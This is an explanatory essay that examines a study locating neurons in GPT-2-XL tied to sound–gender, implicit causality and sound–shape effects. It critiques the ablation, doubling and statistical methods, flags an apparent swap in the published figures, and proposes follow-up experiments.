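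This matters for the other tasks too, because an average logit difference is the net result of many neurons' opposing contributions. Suppose the neurons favouring the target contribute 3.0 in total and those favouring the distractor contribute −2.5, for a difference of 0.5. Removing a few strong target-favouring neurons that together contribute 0.5 would bring the average to zero, even though the remaining ones would still contribute 2.5. So when ablating 50 neurons nearly eliminates an effect, as it did for names, those 50 need not be its only source, or even its main one.

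Duan and colleagues don't report ablating neuron sets of different sizes, which would help show whether the top 50 neurons are the only source of the effect or whether support is widespread. If the top 50 were the only source, removing the next 50 or 500 on the list should have little further effect. If support were widespread, the average should fall below zero and the model should start to prefer the distractor. They also don't report removing the neurons with the most negative scores, which ought to strengthen the effect.

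### Swapping activations between paired sentences

Researchers have several other ways to choose units. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many of them, including ablation, activation swapping and learned masks, in one mathematical framework as interventions on part of the network's computation. In practice, the results depend heavily on what replaces the original activation.

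The replacement value can come from the other sentence in the pair. The researcher runs the model on the Pelcra sentence and records a neuron's activation just before the pronoun. She then runs the Pelcrad sentence, replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded value, and measures how far the preference moves from "he" towards "she". She repeats this for every neuron and every pair.

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's influence passes through a particular intermediate step. Vig and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models in a study of gender bias, using sentences in which someone with a given occupation does something "because he" or "because she". (In mediation analysis, the "direct effect" is the part of the influence that bypasses the intermediate step. In the GPT-2-XL study, the term refers to a neuron's own influence on the output.)

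Swapping one neuron at a time is as slow as ablating one neuron at a time. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that again uses gradients. He illustrates swapping with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary", and a second version in which Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". The shortcut estimates the effect of every possible swap between two such prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a neuron with activation $a_v$ after the vowel ending and $a_c$ after the consonant ending, the estimate is

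$$(a_v - a_c)\,g$$

where $g$ is the slope of "she" minus "he" in the sentence that receives the swap.

This is almost the same as the score used on GPT-2-XL. For one item pair, that score is $a_v g_v - a_c g_c$, with a minus sign because the target changes to "he". If the slope is the same in both sentences, the two expressions are equal, so swapping would also give the three invented neurons the values 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The choice of method matters mainly when the slopes differ, which is more likely if the two names produce very different states in later layers.

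Nanda considers the shortcut a decent approximation for small changes, such as swapping the output of one attention head, and a bad one for large changes, such as swapping a whole residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses that more rigorous methods can test. Swapping a single neuron's output is a small change, so the approximation should usually be adequate here.

Swapping misses neurons that are necessary for the effect but equally active in both sentences, such as one that prepares the model to produce a pronoun at all. That may be desirable, since such a neuron is not specific to the ending. Backup neurons can also hide each other's effects, which is a more serious problem. According to *Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, a guide to mediation methods, a component can also get a low score because its contribution is split across several paths. If the tokenizer splits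 Pelcra and Pelcrad into different numbers of pieces, the researcher has no obvious way to match up the tokens inside the names.

### Contrasting activity between two kinds of input

Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in recognising faces by comparing brain activity when people look at faces with activity when they look at other objects, a method called a localizer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used localizers to find the units in seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, that respond to particular points of grammar.

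In one study, researchers ran each model on grammatical sentences and on ungrammatical versions of the same sentences, and recorded every unit's activation at the last token. They compared the absolute values of the two sets of activations with a *t*-test and kept the 1% of units with the highest *t*-statistics. They then set those units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on held-out sentences. In their main analysis, the units were the individual values in the residual stream after each layer, rather than the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. GPT-2-XL has 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 of these units, so the top 1% contains 768.

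For names, the researcher would compare each neuron's activations after names ending in vowels and names ending in consonants. The vowel neuron would score high, and the *he* neuron would show no difference. The Pelcrad neuron would get a low *t*-statistic however large its one response, so single items distort a localizer's scores less than they distort a plain sum.

The localizer's main weakness is that its comparison ignores the model's output. A neuron that distinguished the endings but had no influence on the pronoun would rank near the top of the localizer's list, although its attribution score would be zero. Ablation can expose this mistake, but it can't find the causally important neurons that the localizer missed. In one of the seven models, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average.

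Taking absolute values also hides units whose activations differ only in sign, such as a unit with an activation of +1 after one ending and −1 after the other. Ranking by the highest *t*-statistic finds only units that are more active in the first condition than in the second, so in the name task, a researcher would have to run the comparison in both directions to find neurons that respond to consonant endings as well.

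### Learning a sparse mask

All the methods so far score neurons individually, so they miss backup neurons. Testing every combination is impractical, since GPT-2-XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) instead trained a search procedure to find a good combination.

They were also dissatisfied with setting neurons to zero, because zero is not necessarily a neuron's "off" state. If a neuron's activation is normally 2 and rises to 3 after a vowel, the information is in the difference, and setting the neuron to zero puts the network in an unusual state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, address the same problem by replacing a component with the constant that harms the model's performance least. They found that this method was better than earlier ones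 at identifying the components important for recalling facts.

De Cao and colleagues let their procedure learn the replacement values together with the choice of neurons. If $h$ is the list of activations, the altered list is

$$\hat{h} = (1 - m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each neuron to replace and a 0 for each neuron to leave alone, and $b$ contains the replacement values. Training adjusts both to make the model switch from the word it prefers to the alternative, for example from "he" to "she". A penalty keeps the number of replaced neurons small, and another term discourages changes to the model's other predictions. Because training by gradients can't jump between 0 and 1, the mask takes intermediate values during training, and the researchers round them at the end.

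They tested this on an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. An LSTM is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. For sentences like those in the study by Vig and colleagues, replacing an average of fewer than six units at a single word switched the pronoun 95.8% of the time.

The method shows which neurons *can* change the answer, and these may not be the ones that normally determine it. When the aim was to produce "he" by changing a single word, every learned replacement value was at the limit of an LSTM unit's range. A neuron held at an extreme value may override a preference that it normally has little effect on. The *he* neuron from the worked example would be ideal for switching "he" to "she", since lowering its activation makes "she" more likely after any name. To find neurons that respond to a name's ending, a researcher would have to train the mask on a different goal,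 such as shrinking the gap between Pelcra and Pelcrad.

The selected units also varied. Over ten runs, the procedure chose ten units at least once, but only three of them every time. When De Cao and colleagues intervened at every word instead of only at the subject, six units appeared across the runs, and only one was among the original ten. The selection can therefore depend on where in the sentence the researcher intervenes, which is another reason the unspecified token position in the GPT-2-XL study matters.

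Learning a mask takes far more data than the name experiment provides. De Cao and colleagues trained a mask on 2,673 pronoun sentences to choose among 1,300 units. The name experiment has 16 sentences and 307,200 neurons, so the procedure could easily find a combination of neurons that worked for those names and no others.

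## What switching off and doubling neurons did in GPT-2-XL

Duan and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on the held-out half of each task under nine conditions. In one, they left the model unchanged. In the other eight, they zeroed or doubled the activations of 5 or 50 neurons, using either the highest-scoring neurons for that task or a random set.

The table gives the average logit difference (target minus distractor), with the standard deviation across sentences in brackets where the study reports one. A positive number means the model's preference was in the same direction as people's.

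| Condition | Sound–gender | Implicit causality | Sound–shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.51 (1.19) | 0.60 (0.39) | 0.13 (0.58) |
| Top 5 ablated | 0.34 (1.04) | 0.24 (0.72) | −0.06 (1.56) |
| Top 50 ablated | 0.03 (0.95) | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.01 (0.39) |
| Top 5 doubled | 0.74 | 1.14 | −0.25 |
| Top 50 doubled | 1.13 | 3.47 | −0.38 |
| 5 random ablated | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 50 random ablated | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.12 |
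| 5 random doubled | 0.49 | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| 50 random doubled | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

The published baseline for sound–shape, 0.13, is probably a mistake, so the last column needs separate treatment.

For names, switching off the top 5 neurons removed a third of the preference, and switching off the top 50 removed 94% of it. In terms of probabilities, the unmodified model typically made the expected pronoun 1.7 times as likely as the other one. This ratio fell to 1.03 with the top 50 switched off and rose to 3.1 with them doubled. For implicit causality, the ratio was 1.8 in the unmodified model, 1.04 with the top 50 neurons switched off, and 32 with them doubled.

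Duan and colleagues describe these increases as improvements in the model's performance. This is reasonable for names, since doubling brings the model closer to the human figure of about 1.4. For implicit causality, the model's 3.47 is above the human figure of about 2.2, though the comparison is rough because it sets whole completions against next-token scores.

The random sets had little effect in these two tasks, never moving the average by more than 0.03. The study reports that doubling random neurons also helped slightly, but doubling five of them lowered the score for names from 0.51 to 0.49. The study gives only one score for each size of random set, so readers can't see how much the result varies between draws. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) handles this better by drawing its control neurons with five different random seeds. More draws would probably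 change little here, because all eight scores are close to the baseline.

Highly active neurons would be a tougher and more informative control than randomly picked ones, because they are at least doing something in the sentence, which a random neuron may not be. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already used this control in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, where they zeroed and doubled neurons in BERT to find those behind facts such as the capital of Ireland. Zeroing neurons chosen by attribution lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, while zeroing a similar number chosen only for being highly active lowered it by 1.5%.

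### Whether the untouched model shows the effects

GPT-2-XL clearly shows implicit causality. Its average of 0.60 is almost nine standard errors above zero, and the average was similar, 0.69, on the half of the sentences used to select neurons.

The evidence is much weaker for names. The average of 0.51 comes from 16 sentences that vary a great deal, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard deviation runs from −0.12 to 1.14. The published test (t(15) = 1.72, p = .053) is one-sided, meaning it can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the human experiments fixed the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .11. Neither value is below the usual threshold of .05, and Duan and colleagues write that the model "marginally replicated" the human tendency.

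Measuring the unmodified model's preference doesn't depend on selecting neurons, so both halves of the sentences can be used. The preference averaged 0.49 in one half and 0.51 in the other. Pooling all 32 sentences gives a t-value of about 2.2 and a two-sided p-value of about .04, so GPT-2-XL probably does have a weak form of the sound–gender association.

All these calculations treat the sentences as independent, and they may not be. The 15 degrees of freedom suggest that the test counted the two sentences in each of eight pairs as separate observations. The 31 for implicit causality, which has 32 pairs in all, suggest the same. (The numbers would also fit a split that put one sentence of every pair in each half. The study doesn't specify.)

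Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for questions that come in groups. When the groups are pairs, it amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{1 + r}$$

where SE is the standard error and $r$ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far too precise. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

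For names, though, the correction could go either way, and the published figures don't show which. If some sentence frames make the model more sensitive to a name's ending, both scores in the pair will be high, $r$ will be positive, and the evidence will be weaker than it looks. But a general lean towards "he" would push the two scores apart, making $r$ negative and the evidence stronger. With eight pairs, the one-sided result would become significant if $r$ were below about −0.2.

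### The comparison missing from the tests

A more serious gap in the published tests is that each compares the average under a single condition with zero, and none compares the ablated model with the untouched one. For names, the p-value rises from .053 before ablation to .46 after the top 50 neurons are removed. Neither result is significant at the .05 level, and the change in p-value doesn't prove that ablation had an effect. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (2005) explains that even when one result is significant and another is not, the two may not differ significantly from each other.

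The implicit causality results show that comparing an average with zero can be misleading. With the top 50 neurons ablated, the average is 0.04 and p = .065. The untouched model's average for names is about thirteen times as large, yet its p-value is almost the same because its scores vary much more (a standard deviation of 1.19, against 0.14 for implicit causality after ablation).

A better test would take each held-out sentence, subtract the score after ablation from the score before, and check whether these differences are above zero on average. Miller recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and GPT-2-XL with and without 50 of its neurons is a case of two models. The standard error of the difference is

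$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the untouched and ablated models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. If the sentences with high scores before ablation still have the highest scores afterwards, $\rho$ is large and even a small drop can be convincing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an idea of the precision available. On a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison has a standard error of about 4%, and averaging out the randomness in the models' answers brings this down to 1–2%. Logit differences don't contain that randomness to begin with.

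The study doesn't report $\rho$, but we can use the published averages and standard deviations to calculate how large $\rho$ would have to be for each drop to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Neurons ablated | Drop in average | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound–gender, top 5 | 0.17 | Above about 0.97 |
| Sound–gender, top 50 | 0.48 | Above about 0.67 |
| Implicit causality, top 5 | 0.36 | Above about −0.58 |
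| Implicit causality, top 50 | 0.56 | Any |

Removing the top 50 neurons for implicit causality certainly had an effect, and removing the top 5 almost certainly did. For names, the drop with 50 neurons removed is probably real too. The two versions of the model differ by only one neuron in 6,000, so a correlation above 0.67 between their scores wouldn't be surprising. The drop from 0.51 to 0.34 with five neurons removed is less certain, because it would be convincing only if the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly. They may well agree that closely with so few neurons missing, but checking this would require the scores for individual sentences.

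### What the standard deviations add

Removing the top 50 neurons left almost the same average in both tasks, 0.03 and 0.04, but the standard deviations show that the removal had very different effects in the two tasks.

For names, the standard deviation fell only from 1.19 to 0.95. The root mean square, which combines the standard deviation with the average to give the typical size of the model's preference in a sentence, whichever its direction, fell from 1.26 to 0.92. The ablated model therefore still favoured one pronoun quite strongly in many sentences, but on average it favoured the expected pronoun about as much as the unexpected one. A general lean towards "he" could produce this pattern, because it cancels out of the average.

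For implicit causality, removing 50 neurons reduced GPT-2-XL's typical preference from 0.71 to 0.14, which makes one pronoun about 1.15 times as likely as the other. The two pronouns became almost equally likely in practically every sentence. The removal therefore seems to have eliminated the verb's influence along with anything else that favoured one of the two characters, including a bias towards "he". This is a first hint that the neurons do something broader than respond to verbs like *scare* and *fear*.

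Removing just the top 5 neurons lowered the average score from 0.60 to 0.24 but nearly doubled the standard deviation, from 0.39 to 0.72. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the share of sentences in which the model preferred the wrong character rose from about 6% to 37%. The five neurons must have mattered a lot in some sentences and little in others. For example, removing a neuron that made "she" more likely only when the woman was the likely cause would lower scores only in those sentences. Individual sentence scores would show whether the drop was concentrated in that half of the sentences, but the study has only averages and standard deviations.

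### Doubling as a second dose

Doubling looks like a separate confirmation of the ablation result. In most cases, it is nearly the same measurement again.

If the neurons' contributions simply add up, as the attribution score assumes, ablation lowers the logit difference by as much as doubling raises it. Let $D(s)$ be the average logit difference with the selected activations at $s$ times their usual value. Then

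$$D(2) = 2D(1) - D(0)$$

A reader who knows the scores for the untouched and ablated models can therefore predict the doubled score without running the experiment.

| Neurons | Drop under ablation | Rise under doubling | Doubled score: predicted | Doubled score: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound–gender, top 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Sound–gender, top 50 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
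| Implicit causality, top 5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Implicit causality, top 50 | 0.56 | 2.87 | 1.16 | 3.47 |

The prediction is off by less than 0.2 in three of the four cases. Dai and colleagues got a similar match in BERT, where zeroing the neurons for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% and doubling them raised it by 31.17%.

Some direct evidence also supports thinking of interventions as doses. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all interventions on an important component on a single scale, which measures the strength and direction of the signal it carries. Across four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined responded linearly to changes on this scale.

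Doubling therefore adds little independent evidence. It uses the same neurons and sentences as ablation, and where the linear relationship holds, any group of neurons that passes the ablation test must also pass the doubling test. This includes neurons selected for the wrong reason, such as one that makes "she" more likely for anyone who seems to be a woman.

The doubling result is some evidence that ablation didn't remove the preference just by damaging the model. Zeroing neurons can put the network in an unusual state, but if that were why the preference disappeared, doubling the same neurons shouldn't have made it stronger.

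### Why doubling 50 neurons had such a large effect

The exception is implicit causality with 50 neurons, where the rise was five times the drop. The other three rises are also a little larger than the corresponding drops, so whatever makes the response nonlinear may affect all four cases.

Self-repair is an obvious possible explanation. When researchers remove one component of a language model, others often seem to compensate, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this to layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream according to its size. Removing a component makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the remaining logits.

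But normalisation doesn't fit the pattern. After ablation, almost no preference remained for it to amplify. Doubling should make the residual stream larger, so the model would divide by a larger number, which would limit the rise. The other kind of self-repair, in which later components counteract the change, doesn't obviously fit either. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components were already opposing the signal before the intervention, and oppose it less when the signal is gone. If their response is linear, they oppose a doubled signal more by the same amount, so the drop and the rise shrink equally.

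A more likely explanation is that some of the selected neurons feed others. If an early neuron's output is the only thing that activates a later neuron, and both are in the top 50, ablation sets both to zero and removes the later neuron's usual contribution. Under doubling, the early neuron's doubled output roughly doubles the later neuron's activation, and the intervention then doubles that again, so the later neuron contributes about four times its usual amount. The rise is therefore about three times the drop from ablation. With a third neuron in the chain, it would be about seven times. A set of 50 neurons can contain far more such chains than a set of 5, which matches where the discrepancy appears.

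This explanation only works if the intervention doubled whatever activation each neuron had in the altered model. If it fixed each neuron at twice its original value, the effects would not compound. The study doesn't specify which method it used. Multiplying the activations by 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5 would help identify the cause by showing whether the effect changes gradually or jumps at some point. Repeating this with the early and late neurons separately would test whether changes to early neurons compound with changes to late ones.

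The attribution scores assume a straight line, so the bend also makes them less reliable. Dai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by averaging the slope over 20 steps between zero and the neuron's actual activation. For a single neuron, that average closely matches the true effect of ablation, no matter how curved the path is. It would not capture the joint effects of neurons that act together.

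### The figures for shapes

The published statistics for the sound–shape task can't be right as they stand. A t-value is the average divided by its standard error, so anyone can recompute it:

| Half | Average (SD) as published | t as published | t recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection half | −0.15 (1.07) | 0.98 | −0.63 |
| Held-out half | 0.13 (0.58) | −0.62 | 1.00 |

A negative average can't have a positive t-value in this test. Each published t-value fits the other half's average and standard deviation almost exactly, so somebody appears to have swapped the t-values. Duan and colleagues' September 2024 preprint has the same figures.

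The mix-up could be in the t-values or in the averages, but the random sets suggest it is in the averages. Changing random neurons barely affected the score in the other two tasks, so the same should be true here. The four random scores (−0.15, −0.12, −0.18 and −0.15) are all close to −0.15 and far from 0.13.

The doubling results also suggest that the held-out baseline is −0.15 rather than 0.13. With a baseline of −0.15, a straight line through the ablated and untouched scores predicts −0.24 for doubling the top 5 neurons and −0.31 for doubling the top 50. The observed scores were −0.25 and −0.38. With a baseline of 0.13, the predictions would be 0.32 and 0.25, which have the wrong sign.

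The true held-out baseline was therefore probably −0.15, with a standard deviation of 1.07, and 0.13 is the value for the half used for selection. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only the original data could confirm it.

The correction doesn't change the main finding for this task. Pooling the two halves gives an average of about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.29 to 0.27, whichever half is which. An effect as large as the one for names is unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. There may also be less independent data than there appears to be. Cai and colleagues used 20 invented words, ten round-sounding and ten spiky-sounding. If the later study used the same words and showed each one with the letters both ways round, the 20 observations in each half may come from as few as ten words.

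The choice of baseline changes how to interpret the interventions. Both ablation and doubling lowered the score relative to a baseline of 0.13, which would be odd for neurons whose contributions add up. Relative to −0.15, ablation raised the score slightly (to −0.06 and 0.01) and doubling lowered it, so the neurons that favoured the human answer on the selection half pushed slightly against it on the held-out half.

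These shifts are too small to count as a finding, since the standard error of the baseline is about 0.24. But an imbalance in how often each letter is correct could produce them. If "A" was correct slightly more often in the selection half, neurons that generally favour "A" would have scored well there. In a set that is balanced overall, "B" must then be correct more often in the held-out half, where the same neurons would hurt performance.

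Ablating the top 50 neurons reduced the standard deviation from 1.07 to 0.39 (or from 0.58, if the published baseline is correct after all). Before ablation, GPT-2-XL favored one letter or the other in individual sentences, and these neurons were responsible for much of that, but their effect did not follow the sound of the words. Duan and colleagues write that ablation had "negligible effects" in this task, which is true only of the average.

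### What the researchers conclude and the limits they name

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-2-XL has specialised neurons for the abilities it shows and none for those it lacks. They regard implicit causality as their most compelling result, and it is the only task where the statistics leave no reasonable doubt about either the effect or its removal.

The second half of that conclusion depends on the shape task, and the researchers are less definite in their discussion of it. They suggest that the model never learned to connect sounds with shapes, that it can't, or that the task needs a more distributed representation. For this last reason, they had expected doubling to help less with shapes before they saw the results. But if representing something takes thousands of neurons, a search for the top 50 will find little whether or not the model has learned it.

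Besides the model's age and size, the researchers name two limitations. The three tasks cover only a narrow part of what people do with language, and changing individual neurons or small groups of them may miss abilities that depend on interactions spread across the network.

Their list leaves out the small number of sentences, although this is the easiest problem to fix. If the true effect for names is about as large as the published one, roughly 45 held-out sentences would give an 80% chance of detecting it in a two-sided test. Detecting the smaller drop from ablating five neurons would take about 75 sentences, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the scores before and after ablation. Researchers can invent that many names in an afternoon, and GPT-2-XL needs very little computing power by current standards.

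## Whether the neurons serve the effect or something broader

Duan and colleagues measured two of their three effects, the sound–gender association and implicit causality, by comparing "she" and "he". Neurons that handle the gender of pronouns could therefore pass both tests without responding to the ending of a name or the meaning of a verb.

A neuron that always pushes towards "he" doesn't affect the comparison, because its contribution cancels within an item pair. The rival explanation requires neurons that track the model's current guess about gender, whatever that guess is based on, and make the matching pronoun more likely.

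The way GPT-2 models handle familiar names makes such neurons plausible. When the last word carries no gender information, attention has to bring it in from an earlier position, as *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) explains. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) traces the route in GPT-2 small for prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". Components in the lowest layer process the name, attention heads in layers 4 and 6 pick up the result, and heads in layers 9 and 10 produce the "he". If GPT-2-XL works similarly, an invented name, a familiar name and a verb like *fear* could all feed the same last stage, and only the earlier stages would be specific to one effect.

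### A neuron that writes one word

A neuron in GPT-2 Large, the next model down in size, shows how a last stage can be misleading. The test text describes someone climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then starts a matching sentence about an apple tree and stops after "picked". The model predicts "an" as the next word with 64% probability. When *lemon* replaces *apple*, it predicts "a". Copying the activation of one neuron, number 892 in layer 31, from the apple sentence into the lemon sentence restores half of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a".

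Someone who had tested only fruit might call this a neuron for apples. But over some ten million tokens of varied text, the model predicted "an" more often the more active the neuron was. The neuron's output weights also match "an" better than any other token. It writes "an", and earlier parts of the model work out when an "an" is due. (Not every neuron is this tidy. Another one in the same model raises both "though" and "however".)

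This neuron would probably pass every test in the GPT-2-XL study. A researcher who selected it using examples about apples and lemons would also find it active on held-out examples about oranges. Zeroing it would weaken the preference for "an" and doubling it would strengthen it, while changing random neurons would have no effect.

Researchers can run the same check on output weights for pronouns in minutes. Let $\mathbf{u}_{\text{she}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{he}}$ be the lists of numbers by which the model converts the residual stream into the logits of the two words. Leaving the final normalisation aside,

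$$c_j = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{\text{she}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{he}})$$

is the amount by which one unit of neuron $j$'s activation directly raises "she" over "he". A neuron with a large positive value writes "she", one with a large negative value writes "he", and one with a value near zero can influence the choice only through later layers. Duan and colleagues don't report these values.

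The selection score is ambiguous, which affects what kinds of neurons could have been selected. If the score was the direct effect, each neuron's contribution to a sentence was its activation times $c_j$, with the sign reversed where the target was "he", so a neuron with $c_j$ near zero would be unlikely to reach the top 50. All the selected neurons would directly push the output toward one pronoun over the other in both tasks, and the only open question would be what activates them. If the score was the total effect, the sets may also include neurons that detect the name or the verb.

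### What the spread of scores suggests

The published standard deviations provide some indirect evidence. Removing the top 50 neurons lowers the standard deviation of the implicit causality scores from 0.39 to 0.14, and the scores cluster near zero, as they would if the model had lost the contrast between "he" and "she" altogether.

At least two other explanations fit the same numbers. The verb may be almost the only thing in these sentences that favours one character, in which case ablating neurons specific to implicit causality would leave just as little preference for either character. Or the ablation may have damaged the model so badly that it no longer expects a pronoun after "because". The logit difference would not reveal this, because it is zero whether the two pronouns have probabilities of 40% each or 0.04% each.

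For names, the scores stayed spread out, so GPT-2-XL evidently kept some preference between the pronouns. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which both selections found the same neurons and the model uses only those neurons for pronoun gender.

The default towards "he" might account for what remained after the ablation. If the ablated model favored "he" by the same amount after every name, regardless of its ending, the remaining standard deviation of 0.95 would mean a lead of about 0.92, making "he" 2.5 times as likely as "she". The removed neurons would then have carried the evidence that someone is a woman, while the default remained in neurons that the selection doesn't pick out.

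### The experiment that would decide it

Researchers could start testing the pronoun explanation by comparing the two existing lists of neurons. Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 307,200 share 0.008 neurons on average, so even a handful of shared neurons would be informative, although two sets of highly active neurons will overlap more than random sets do.

The main step is to ablate each set on both tasks. The researchers would also add sentences that state the gender outright, such as "Although the woman was sick" and "Although the man was sick", and measure how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text. The hypotheses make different predictions:

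| Measurement | Separate neurons for each effect | Shared pronoun neurons | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on both lists | Almost none | Many | Any number |
| Name effect, implicit causality set removed | Stays | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Implicit causality, name set removed | Stays | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| "The woman" and "the man", either set removed | Preference stays | Preference shrinks | Preference shrinks |
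| Ordinary text, either set removed | Little change | Worse at pronouns | Worse throughout |

Under all three hypotheses, removing a set of neurons removes the effect the researchers selected it for. The published results include only that comparison, so they can't show which hypothesis is correct.

It is quite possible that removing the implicit causality neurons would eliminate both effects, while removing the name neurons would weaken only the name effect. The implicit causality neurons would then seem to serve pronouns in general, and the name neurons something narrower. The standard deviations give slight support for this outcome.

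Sentences that state the person's gender need to be scored by the difference in logits between "she" and "he". After "the woman", the logit for "she" may be 4 higher than the logit for "he". If removing some neurons reduced that difference by 0.5, the model would still choose the right pronoun every time, and a count of its errors would wrongly suggest that those neurons had no effect on the prediction.

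It would also help to measure one of the effects without pronouns. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (2022) scores the model on "he" and "she" and uses each pair of names in both orders, so that a fixed preference for "he" isn't mistaken for an effect of the verb. But both effects are still measured with the same two words. After "Gary scared Anna because", researchers could compare the tokens "Gary" and "Anna" instead. If the verb still shifted the model's preference between the names with the implicit causality neurons switched off, those neurons would be serving the pronouns rather than the effect.

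Duan and colleagues report none of these tests, and nobody appears to have published them for the same neurons since.

### Neurons for gender in other models

The closest published experiment is in *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), which tests whether removing gender stereotypes from Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B also removes their knowledge of words that have a gender by definition. The test items include "The nurse is nice, isn't", where only a stereotype suggests "she", and "The woman is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of "woman".

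They selected neurons on stereotype prompts such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:" and zeroed the top 50. They then measured how the model divided its probability among the expected word, its opposite and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". These are the averages for Llama:

| Answer | Stereotype items: before / after | Factual items: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 68% / 47% | 91% / 80% |
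| Opposite gender | 29% / 24% | 7% / 12% |
| Neutral word | 3% / 29% | 1% / 8% |

Neurons that the researchers had chosen for stereotypes also turned out to support stated gender. The expected word lost more probability in the stereotype items, but most of that went to the neutral word. If one compares only the two gendered words, as the GPT-2-XL study does, the factual items suffered more. There the expected word went from 12.8 times as probable as its opposite to 6.5 times, and in the stereotype items only from 2.3 times to 2.0. (These are ratios of average probabilities, so they are rough.)

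Veloso and Schütze also tried removing only neurons that appeared on the stereotype list and no other. Llama's preferred answers did not change, so the neurons that mattered were apparently those shared with other lists.

Olmo has a neuron of the kind that the rival explanation requires. It sits in layer 29, raises "she", "her" and "herself", and lowers "he" and "his". It was selected for pronouns after names like Mary, after nouns like *sister*, and after stereotyped descriptions like *nurse*. The Llama neurons selected in all the pronoun tasks mostly distinguish "his" or "him" from "he", which is a difference in grammatical case, not gender.

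Another of their results shows that ablation can make a model predict fewer pronouns overall, which a logit difference can miss. Across a set of pronoun prompts, Olmo's ten most likely next words for each prompt included 308 personal pronouns in total. Zeroing five neurons reduced that to 130, and verbs took many of their places.

None of this evidence involves invented names, so it can't establish what the neurons in GPT-2-XL do, but it is good reason to take the pronoun explanation seriously.

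Which neurons count as "gender neurons" depends on how researchers select them. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that are more active on one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than on the other two. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, these neurons were concentrated in the first three layers, whereas the pronoun neurons that Veloso and Schütze list are all in the last few. Each sentence in that dataset contains a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun, so the early neurons may simply respond to those words.

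To test their neurons, You et al. masked those for two genders and asked the models to rewrite sentences in the third. The share of words in the target gender changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. Human judges saw a larger difference, finding the target gender in about 97% of the rewritten sentences with masking, compared with 86% without it. So these neurons may have a causal role, but it looks modest.

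### Damage to the whole model

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) gives the best reason to test general ability. It examines how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". One important neuron, in layer 20, promotes words like "woman" and "mother". Its activation was 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard, as expected of a gender neuron.

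Their method also ranked some neurons in very early layers highly, and these respond to the marker that opens every text. Zeroing two of them lowered the model's accuracy in reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and in arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model answered 1 when asked for 3 + 5. A study that measured only how the model chose between "woman" and "man" could easily have mistaken these two for gender neurons.

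Random ablation gives almost no protection against this mistake. If GPT-2-XL had two such neurons, only about one in 3,000 random sets of 50 neurons would include at least one of them. In *GKnow*, zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed the share of the expected answer by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

A better control would replace each selected neuron with another from the same layer that is about as active in the same sentences. Matching by layer matters because a change in an early layer passes through more of the model. With a thousand such control sets, researchers could see how often changing similarly active neurons at the same depth does as much harm. To address the pronoun explanation too, they would also have to match the neurons on $c_j$, so that the controls promote "she" or "he" just as strongly.

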